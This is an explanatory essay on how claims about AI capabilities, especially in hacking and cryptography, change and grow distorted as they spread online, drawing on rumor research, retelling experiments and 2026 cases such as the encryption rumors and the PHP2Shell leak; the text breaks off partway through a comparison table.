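# How claims about AI model capabilities spread and distort in online communities

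## What a capability claim says and how it can go wrong

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI model can do a given task under given conditions. Developers make such claims when they release a model, testers when they publish results, and users all the time, sometimes about models that nobody outside the developer has tried. The wording changes as the claims spread through social media, forums and chat groups. Some end up too strong, some end up too weak, and some keep circulating after a newer model has made them false. Such errors can do real damage in biology and hacking, where a claim may be an early public sign of danger or may frighten people over nothing.

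The invented claim "Model M can find serious flaws in widely used software" is too vague to be simply true or false. A reader would need to know which version of M is meant, what exactly the task was, how much help the model had, what it is being compared with, what counts as success, how many attempts it took and who is reporting. Even for the same model on the same day, the claim can be true or false depending on these details.

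### The parts of a claim

The model name in a capability claim usually covers several models, and neighbouring versions can differ enormously. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two models made by their employer, Anthropic. Each model had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. A post saying that "Claude" could write browser exploits would have been right about Mythos Preview but largely wrong about Opus 4.6. Even an exact name can mislead. Iacono (2026) notes in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that Anthropic's service could pass some requests for Fable 5 to a different model, Opus 4.8.

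A capability claim also needs to describe the task accurately. "Mythos broke Firefox 181 times" would be an overstatement, because the 181 exploits worked against a test harness that imitated one part of Firefox and lacked the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the machine. Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit that chained four flaws and escaped a browser's sandboxes, so the wider claim has some support, but only from a single case.

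A model's success rate also depends on how much material it is given. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's model o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) reports that o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines of relevant code, but in only 1 of 100 when given about 12,000 lines, though in the runs with more code it also found a similar flaw that was new to him.

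Heelan's numbers also show how the number of attempts affects a claim. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, which evaluators call pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.08, that is 8% for one run, 57% for ten and more than 99.9% for a hundred. Someone who tries o3 once will probably report that it can't find the flaw, while someone who runs it a hundred times and posts the best transcript will report that it can, and both are honest. The same arithmetic applies to failures. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, missed the flaw in all 100 of Heelan's runs, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

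Prices depend on attempts in the same way. The run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and warn that the smaller one makes sense only in hindsight. (The thousand runs also yielded several dozen other findings, so charging the whole sum to one flaw would be unfair in the other direction.)

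Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompting, tools and effort that bring out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide from nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to record how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, which company serves the model and whether its safeguards are on. Each of these can change the result. Small losses also compound. In an illustration from Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance together leave only 39% of it if the losses are independent. The figure is a rough guide because real settings interact. Of the audit's full-text papers on reasoning models, only about a fifth disclosed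 whether reasoning was on or off. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a poor result is due to the model or the test.

The significance of a capability claim also depends on the baseline. The invented claim "M can find serious flaws" is news only if earlier tools could not find them. Carlini and colleagues write that the older Opus 4.6 had already found high- and critical-severity flaws "almost everywhere we looked". By their account, the claim was true before Mythos Preview existed, and the large change was in writing exploits. The comparison may come out differently against other baselines, such as a skilled human auditor or a fuzzer (a program that feeds software millions of random inputs and checks for crashes).

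The choice of measure can change how large an advance looks, as well as whether there seems to be one at all, so a sceptic and an enthusiast can each quote a correct number. Anthropic runs its models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause in each on five tiers, from a basic crash up to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 produced around 250 crashes on the two lowest tiers and Mythos Preview produced 595, a bit more than twice as many. On the top tier, Mythos Preview scored ten and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Counts of fixed bugs also depend on what is counted. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched 271 vulnerabilities after a search with Mythos Preview, while the official advisory credited Claude on three catalogued ones.

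A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, removes some of this freedom but still requires judgement. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that a score is evidence from which someone infers a capability, and that the inference rests on assumptions testers often leave unstated. Benchmarks can also be too easy to measure a new model. Anthropic explained in a later post that when it announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model, so the company relied on showcase findings.

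The source is a special case because who reports a result doesn't affect what M can do, only what others can check. Much of the public evidence about a new model comes from its system card, the document in which the developer reports its own tests at release. The developer has the best access to the model but also a commercial interest in it. In April 2026, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were fully patched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of nearly all of them. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the documents, which they can use later to prove that the documents existed, but which don't yet let anyone verify the contents. At that time it was true that "Anthropic reports that M can do this", but the claim that "Independent tests show that M can do this" would have needed other evidence.

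### Once, reliably, for a novice, in the world

Even when a capability claim includes every other detail, people use "can" to mean at least four things: the model did the task once, it does the task reliably, it helps a novice do the task, or it has already caused harm.

One verified success shows that a model did something once, but some philosophers require more than that for a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account on which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This seems too strict for hacking, where an attacker may need only one success, provided there is an easy test to separate successes from failures. Such a test exists for memory errors. Anthropic used it to check findings by Opus 4.6 and sent 112 bugs to Firefox, all of which proved real. Without such a test, a low success rate means a lot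 of work sorting real findings from false ones. Heelan put his own ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

Reliability is separate from average score, and a higher score is poor evidence of it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models repeatedly on two benchmarks. One of their twelve measures is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is a model's success rate on a given task. It equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers found that large gains in capability over two years of model releases had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may be more reliable, but showing that requires measuring their reliability directly.

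A claim that a model helps novices is a claim about how people perform with it. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use. An uplift study therefore needs a comparison group, such as one with internet access but no AI, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) specify in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to mean help for bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. People arguing about uplift online may therefore mean different things by the word.

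Carlini and colleagues make a claim about novices that falls short of an uplift result. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine overnight, and they had a working exploit by morning. That is striking, but the novices were engineers at an AI company, and no similar group tried the task without the model.

Claims of harm need evidence from outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence, mostly from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. Evidence of use doesn't show that the model caused harm, since the attackers might have managed without it. Harm doesn't prove that a model is reliable either, because a model that fails nine times in ten can still do damage the other time.

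### Errors in both directions

An overclaim overstates what a model can do, and an underclaim understates it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) observes that AI enthusiasts and people who fear that AI will end humanity both tend to overclaim. Underclaims often come from slogans such as "just autocomplete." That phrase describes how developers first train a language model, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, but people mistake it for a limit on what a finished product with tools and search can do. Underclaims also come from careful research with imprecise summaries. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts in their audit draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the studies tested particular models that were often well behind the best available.

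Overclaims waste attention. A language model can produce a plausible but false bug report in moments, and the volunteers or staff who maintain the software then have to work out that it is wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls this burden asymmetric. Overclaims can also lead to bad rules, because a government that acts on a false alarm may entrench a measure that doesn't work. Even when an overclaim alarms nobody, people who believe it may deploy the model too early and check it too little.

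Underclaims leave less time to prepare for attacks. If officials and developers believe that models can't help with an attack, they have little reason to fund defences, and attackers who know better get a head start. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". Several developers faced it in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models gave such help. Safeguards are easier to remove later than laws, so it seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before passing a law.

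### Rumors, cascades and the places where claims circulate

Many claims about unreleased models are rumors, meaning unconfirmed statements that people spread to make sense of something uncertain. A rumor may well be true, because the word means only that the claim is unconfirmed at the time.

Research on how claims spread uses "cascade" in two senses. Network scientists mean the tree formed by one original post and everyone who passed it on, here called a reshare cascade. Economists use "information cascade" for people following what others chose or said instead of their own evidence, here called herding. Either can occur without the other. Ten thousand people may reshare a joke about model M without believing it, which produces a large reshare cascade but no herding. A map of reshares would also miss herding among a dozen commentators who each write a new post calling M a breakthrough only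 because the others did.

The venues differ in what they reward and in how much an outsider can see.

- X is the fastest and most public. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* calls it the "de facto AI town square", where leak accounts, aggregators and commentators feed on one another's posts.
- Reddit consists of topic communities with their own moderators. Users' votes decide which posts rise, and several large communities deal with AI models.
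- Hacker News, a link-sharing site run by the startup investor Y Combinator, draws many programmers. Claims there usually arrive as a link to a longer source, with the dispute in the comments.
- LessWrong is a forum for long posts, many of them about the risks of AI. Its readers tend to expect an argument along with the claim.
- Discord hosts chat servers, some open and some by invitation. Search engines don't index the messages, so claims often leave as screenshots, without the conversation around them.
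- Criminal forums carry advertisements for hacking tools and for AI models without safeguards. Sellers gain from exaggeration, and most outsiders see only what security companies choose to publish.

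## Where claims start, and why secrecy leaves room for rumor

A capability claim usually starts with someone who has seen more of a model than the reader has: the company that built it, an employee, a leaker, a researcher, or a user with early access. These sources have different reasons for speaking up and tend to make different mistakes.

### Company announcements and system cards

A developer announcing a model wants to attract customers, investors and recruits. Outright falsehoods are risky once outsiders can test the model, so developers more often report a true result without the conditions that limit it. The launch post gives the headline number, but the conditions are often deep in the system card. When the news is about a hazard, the same commercial interest gives the developer a reason to reassure people instead.

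Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) carefully measured how much distortion happens at this first step in health research, in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the research papers behind them, and 668 news stories, and scored how strongly each text stated its claims. For a study that found only a correlation, the scale rose from "wine is associated with cancer" to "wine might increase cancer risk" to "wine increases cancer risk". They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper.

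| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news with it, if the release had it | Share of news with it, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages. For causal claims, the odds that a story contained exaggeration were 81 to 19 when the release was exaggerated and 18 to 82 when it was not, a ratio of about 20. The 56 in the last row is much less certain because it is based on 115 stories, and its confidence interval runs from 15 to 211.

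The study is observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news. A journalist who never opened the release might have drawn the same overblown conclusion from the paper. But Sumner and colleagues cite other evidence that press releases are the main source of science news, so this is a weak explanation for most of the pattern. They also found little evidence that exaggeration increased coverage. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with inflated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

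The finding most likely to hold for AI is that people who retell a claim inherit its wording, because commentators on a new model also work fast and from text that the company supplies. The baseline for judging exaggeration is weaker, though, because an AI developer often writes both the announcement and the technical report behind it, whereas Sumner and colleagues could compare a press release with a peer-reviewed paper. The result on news coverage may not apply to AI at all, since editors decided what to print in 2011 and anyone can repost on X. The study also counted exaggeration, so it gives no estimate of how often a source undersells a finding.

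### Staff posts, leaks and code

Employees of AI companies often know a lot but can disclose very little of it, so they drop hints and readers guess the rest. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, describes how teasers from OpenAI staff promoting new reasoning models fed a viral rumor that the company had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that a human can. The writer Gwern Branwen thought OpenAI staff sounded oddly euphoric in their posts and inferred that they might have seen their models begin to improve themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had not built AGI and told fans to cut their expectations "100x". Earlier that month, he had written on his blog that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build it.

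Staff can also make specific claims that are wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI employees said a model had solved open Erdős problems when it had instead found the solutions in published papers.

Leakers gain followers by being first. In August 2026 Axios described the path that a leak typically takes on X. It might begin with "leo", an account with more than 34,000 followers and a reputation for reliability. "Chubby", the account of Kim Isenberg, picks it up and passes it to more than 130,000. An AI writer, investor or chief executive then speculates on the basis of Chubby's post, and everyone else trades theories about the speculation. Chubby's audience is almost four times leo's, so many readers probably meet the claim second-hand, without whatever leo wrote about its origin. (Follower counts are only a rough guide, because the audiences overlap and X also shows posts to people who follow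 neither account.)

Some accounts stay closer to the evidence. TestingCatalog, with 73,000 followers, posts about unreleased models and features, and Tibor Blaho, with 39,400, finds them by reverse engineering finished software. A model's name in an app's code is decent evidence that the model exists or that someone planned it, but almost no evidence of what it can do. People who repost such finds easily go from saying that a model exists to making claims about its abilities.

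An informed guess can pass for a leak in the same way. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had already trained a Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Within about a day, AI news accounts were spreading the theory with siren emojis.

### Preprints and users' own tests

Researchers compete for citations and for being first, but they usually state their results with some care. Misunderstanding tends to start with their titles and the everyday words they borrow as technical terms. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, criticise terms that have a narrow technical definition but invite a much broader everyday reading. One of their examples is the paper that introduced "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers left open whether the network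 was actually "reasoning", but their title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues add that a misreading can be useful even if nobody intends it, since a speaker can always retreat to the narrow definition when challenged. Their warning about titles is fair, but it is harder to know how many readers are misled, because every technical field borrows ordinary words and readers usually manage.

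Users who try a new model have no product to sell, but striking results get attention, and users usually don't post dull ones. They also tend to run a task only once or twice, without recording their settings, and Heelan's runs of o3 showed that one try reveals little.

When a model is unnamed, users also have to guess which model they are testing. In August 2026, people on X suspected that Anthropic was trying out a successor to Fable 5 on some accounts. Suppose the suspicion was false, and a thousand users gave the ordinary Fable 5 a task at which it succeeds 5% of the time. About fifty would see it do something they thought it couldn't do, and could sincerely report a stronger model. Someone who gets a poor answer from the old model can also mistake it for the new one and conclude that the new one is a disappointment.

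### Why rumor grows where facts are missing

Most of this guesswork happens because the people who know more are silent. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumor in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, times the ambiguity of the evidence about it:

*R* ~ *i* × *a*

Because the formula multiplies the two, there should be no rumor if either is zero. People don't spread rumors about things that don't matter to them or that they can look up.

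The formula is famous, but there is little evidence for it. Allport and Postman arrived at it by reasoning about wartime rumors and measured neither importance nor ambiguity. Without scales for both, nobody can tell whether they multiply, add up or combine in some other way.

Later researchers kept uncertainty in their explanations of rumor but changed much of the rest. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in *Improvised News* (1966), treated rumor as a group's attempt to work out what is going on when people want more news than official channels supply. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow thought importance was too vague a concept and made anxiety central, alongside general uncertainty, people's credulity and their stake in the outcome. Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia, in *Rumor Psychology* (2007), add that rumors help people manage possible threats.

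These accounts suggest different remedies. If ambiguity is the main cause, a developer can shrink a rumor by publishing facts. If anxiety matters more, facts will help mostly when they calm people or make clear what to do.

Dangerous capabilities combine all of these conditions. They could affect almost anyone, and developers hold back the details for good reason. A published exploit helps attackers until everyone has installed the fix, and no software update can protect people from a published pathogen recipe. Restrictions on access add to the uncertainty, because people without access have to rely on what those with it choose to disclose. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a group that later grew to roughly 150, according to Defense One (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government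 wanted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to go only to approved partners at first.

Secrecy can be partial, however. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab Gain Traction*, the cryptographer Yu Yu told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack on encryption should announce the attack, withhold the details and give the world time to switch. Security researchers handle software flaws in roughly this way. In cryptography, this approach has a drawback, because rivals who learn only that a certain method is breakable know where to focus their own effort. A vaguer announcement would help them less, but the public would have to guess more.

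### The encryption rumors of late 2026

That problem arose in November and December 2026, when a rumor spread that an AI company had broken RSA on ordinary computers. Much of the internet's security relies on methods such as RSA, which is safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. A large enough quantum computer could do that, so governments and companies have begun moving to "post-quantum" methods based on other mathematics.

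Part of the early evidence was the lack of news about cryptography. AI systems had been proving theorems in one field of mathematics after another, and on 28 November Cook (2026) noted in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the list. He also gave a reason for doubt: an attack needs a new idea, so proving a theorem that everyone already believes doesn't break any codes.

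In *Every call*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote on 27 November that he had specific information about one coming breakthrough, which would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard "endless rumors" of worse. He knew nothing specific about these but felt unable to dismiss them, because earlier rumors about the labs' mathematics had so often proved right.

Over the following weekend the two merged. Tangermann reports that an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, shared a link to a statement that a group of cryptography experts had not yet published, and that Elon Musk said he was hearing the RSA rumor "from a few people". On Monday, 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a standard version of the method. The headline on Tangermann's article presented this review as a warning, "German Cybersecurity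 Agency Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked". The review now looked like a second source for the rumor, although reviewing a rumor does not confirm it.

The breakthrough that Aaronson knew about became public the same day, partly by accident. Charles Hoskinson had heard of it in advance and posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title, a string of characters that would let him prove later that he had known it. A hash is very hard to reverse, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that another user, Michael DeBono, used two AI models to help him guess titles until one matched.

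The paper, from Anthropic, concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods. It gave a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size *n*, the number of steps grows like *n* raised to some power of log *n*, which is far slower than exponential growth. Aaronson considered this a huge development but not an imminent danger. The attack needs a quantum computer, the constants in the running time are enormous, and the affected systems apparently don't rely on lattices alone. He warned, however, that constants often improve. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, complained of the "scarier headlines" that followed.

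The sceptics' case weakened on 2 December, when three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in their joint notice, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may both be true, because the NSA protects information that must stay secret for decades, and an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method exists.

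The next day *The New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request came weeks before the RSA rumors, and that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it.

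On 5 December the companies responded to the wider story in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that each had found weaknesses and reported them to the government, and said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not mention a request to pause.

| Question | What companies or officials stated | What readers had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| What did the companies find? | Weaknesses in the mathematics of "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" | Whether this means RSA, elliptic curves (which secure Bitcoin, among much else) or another method |
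| What is safe? | The post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency | Which older methods are also safe |
| How serious is it? | No immediate threat to the public | How far the findings are from a working attack, and how long "immediate" lasts |
| When and how did they find them? | "In recent months", while testing unreleased models | The methods and exact dates, which the companies withheld |
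| Did research pause? | Nothing | Whether the press reports were right, and who complied |

The companies chose to name the methods that were safe but not the ones that were weak, so that defenders could switch without attackers learning what to target. People still speculated. According to The Rupture Brief, the price of bitcoin rose about 3% that Saturday and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, although the companies had said nothing about bitcoin. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, took the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was near. The companies' plans are perhaps better evidence than their wording. They moved up the deadline for switching their own systems to post-quantum methods from several years out to the first half of 2027, which suggests real concern but not an emergency.

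On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) supplied some of the missing details in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming his sources. He reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government had asked for a pause, and it was unclear whether every company complied. If he is right, the claim that "AI has broken RSA" was overstated, and those who had called Aaronson an irresponsible rumormonger were too dismissive.

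VandeHei also writes that private talks began in the summer and that the secret held for months. This fits Allport and Postman's formula only loosely, because the subject was just as important in August and outsiders knew even less about it then. The rumor took off after people learned from hints that there was something to find out, which is closer to Shibutani's view that rumor arises when official channels fail to meet the demand for news. Aaronson wondered why Anthropic had not released the lattice paper once the talk began, since the paper posed no imminent threat. An earlier release would at least have let people distinguish the harmless discovery from the undisclosed ones.

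The reported pause raised the separate question of whether to slow the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, had argued against this the day before the joint statement. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had their own reasons to continue the research, cited her in their statement to support it.

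VandeHei reports the opposite worry among intelligence officials, that China might steal the work. The strength of Goldwasser's argument depends largely on how far ahead the American companies are. If rivals would soon find the same weaknesses, a pause would mainly leave defenders less time. If the companies are several years ahead, the research could create something worth stealing before most of the internet has switched. In early December, outsiders could not judge which case was closer to the truth, because the companies had withheld the findings and their dates.

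## How a claim changes as it is retold

In the encryption rumors, a single headline turned a German agency's review of a claim into a warning. Most claims are retold many more times than that. Psychologists have studied how messages change in retelling since at least the 1930s, mostly by passing stories down a line of people and comparing the last version with the first.

### Leveling, sharpening and assimilation

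The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularized a method he called serial reproduction in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story or looked at a drawing and reproduced it from memory a little later. A second person did the same with that version, and so on down the chain. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English readers found strange. It became shorter with each retelling, names and numbers disappeared early, and people dropped or replaced whatever made no sense to them. In one series of drawings, an owl gradually became a cat.

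Allport and Postman, who also proposed the formula linking rumor to importance and ambiguity, adapted the method in the 1940s. One volunteer described a picture of a busy scene to a second, who couldn't see it. The second told a third, until six or seven people had taken a turn. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. Allport and Postman described three changes:

- **Leveling.** People drop details, so the account gets shorter and simpler.
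- **Sharpening.** The few details that remain take up more of the story, and people often enlarge them.
- **Assimilation.** People bend what is left to fit their expectations, interests and habits of speech.

Their most famous picture showed a white man with a razor arguing with a Black man in a subway car. In more than half of the chains that used it, someone put the razor in the Black man's hand. Later writers distorted the study itself. Molly Treadway and Michael McCloskey, in *Cite Unseen* (1987), found that psychologists and lawyers had retold it as evidence that eyewitnesses misremember what they see, although the people who moved the razor had only heard the picture described.

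Participants in these chains could not ask questions or check the story, as people do when a claim matters to them. Allport and Postman conceded this limitation, but they thought that laboratory conditions reduced distortion in other ways. Their volunteers were trying to be accurate and retold the story at once, whereas people who pass on a real rumor may have waited days and may want it to be true. However, the sociologist Theodore Caplow followed rumors in a US Army unit during the Second World War and reported in *Rumors in War* (1947) that they did not become noticeably less accurate as they spread.

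Resharing a post online keeps every word of a claim, so most of the distortion probably happens when somebody writes a headline, a summary or a caption for a screenshot.

### Chain experiments on risk

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, dealt with half of the objection by letting people talk freely. They formed 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a common but controversial antibacterial chemical, and then discussed its risks with the second person. The second talked to the third, and so on. Listeners could ask questions but couldn't check the answers against the articles.

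Most of the content disappeared as people passed it on. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked each one. In a chain they considered typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces, of which 13 survived the next step and three survived to the end, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces along the way, two of which lasted. Losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about 20% per step. The messages in different chains also became less alike. At the first position, an average of 53% of the pieces in one chain's message were missing from another's. By the tenth position, 87% were missing.

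Losing 20% of the details at each rewriting is serious for a claim that depends on many of them. A capability claim depends on about seven, from the model version to the source. If each has an independent 80% chance of surviving a rewriting, all seven have about a 21% chance of surviving one rewriting and under a 1% chance of surviving three. The 20% figure comes from conversations about a chemical, so this is only an illustration, but any claim that needs all of its details is vulnerable to the same kind of loss.

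The general impression of danger survived much better than the facts. Both reassuring and worrying sentences became rarer along the chain, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster. People who were more worried about triclosan tended to pass on a more worrying mix, though the correlation was modest (0.25). Listeners in turn moved toward the tone of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues described this with a simple rule:

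new worry = old worry + *s* × (negative share of the message − old worry)

Worry runs from 0 to 1, and *s*, the strength of influence, was about 0.45 in the experiment. Someone with a worry of 0.5 who hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.5 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.5), or about 0.64, and passes on a more negative message than they would have before. In computer simulations with this rule, messages usually ended up strongly positive or negative after 50 retellings, even if they started neutral. The direction depended mostly on what the group believed at the start. If this model of retelling is right, a forum of AI enthusiasts would exaggerate a claim about a new AI model and a forum of sceptics would play it down, even if both started from the same system card.

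Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether this gets worse with dreaded risks, meaning those that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Many fears about AI and biological weapons fit that description. Jagiello and Hills recruited 154 people for 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Later people saw only the previous message. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches, and in one of them the sixth person also received the original documents.

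In the nuclear messages, 74% of statements were negative, compared with 65% in the food messages. The negative share rose significantly along the chain only for nuclear energy, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how that share changed. The study therefore supports the claim that messages about dreaded risks such as nuclear energy are more negative overall better than the claim that they become more negative faster. With only seven chains per topic, it could easily have missed a real difference in the rate of change.

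As for the other half of the objection, about checking, people in the split chains who saw the originals again distorted far fewer statements (20% against 61%). But their messages about nuclear energy were still much more negative than those at the start of the chain, and not significantly less negative than those of people who never saw the documents. Going back to the source seems to correct facts better than tone. Across both topics, people who already knew more passed on less negative messages.

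The most frightened people don't necessarily exaggerate most. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports a later experiment that reused the triclosan articles with written messages and found the effect named in the title.

### The same changes in a capability claim

None of these experiments used claims about AI, but the three changes are easy to translate. The examples here are invented.

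| Change | Original claim | Retold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leveling: the baseline goes | M found 12 flaws in this program, and the previous model found 11 | M found 12 flaws in this program |
| Sharpening: a test becomes the world | M took over a browser in a test with one protection removed | M can take over people's browsers |
| Assimilation: two findings merge | M wrote an exploit. In a separate trial, a novice found a flaw with M's help | A novice wrote an exploit with M's help |
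| Leveling that produces an underclaim | M failed at the task without tools | M failed at the task |

The missing baseline is the hardest change to notice, because everything left in the sentence is true and only a reader who knows there was a comparison can tell that it is gone. Merging two results into one, which Allport and Postman called assimilation by condensation, happens because one item is easier to remember than two. In this example, the merger also turns two modest results into an uplift claim that nobody tested.

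### The PHP2Shell leak

A leak on 20 October 2026 allows an unusually close comparison between a rumor and the facts. It revealed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws, which people called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. AI had helped to expose them.

The story of AI's role had already lost some detail by the time the public heard it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first signs of the worse flaw to 2024, when a human developer noticed them while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody found a concrete way to exploit it, the security team could not agree on a fix, and work stalled repeatedly over months. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August one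 of its researchers reported an attack with the same root cause that could run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported further attack routes on 24 August.

Wiz researchers Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) write in *PHP2Shell* that AI models made the work practical and that they could build and adapt exploits for several applications in hours. Their full title makes the stronger claim that AI uncovered flaws "affecting 70% of the Internet", though their text gives the figure for websites. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, likewise used a headline about AI finding two critical flaws. Both headlines leave out the developer who saw the problem in 2024. A more careful version is that AI helped researchers turn a suspected weakness into working attacks. How much it helped is unclear, since nobody ran the same search without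 AI and the PHP team was small and busy. OpenAI and Wiz also benefit from the stronger version. Still, two years had passed without anyone demonstrating an attack, so it would be wrong to dismiss AI's part as marketing.

The companies and the PHP team had planned to publish on Thursday, 22 October. Around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous Hacker News post that soon disappeared, though by then people on X and Mastodon were sharing screenshots of it. An image of an attack tool leaked too, and a short video was online briefly. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP brought its release forward to Wednesday at 14:00 UTC.

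For about a day, most people had only screenshots and second-hand summaries. Daubois later compared them with the official advisories.

| Detail | What circulated | PHP's official notices |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score, out of 10 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
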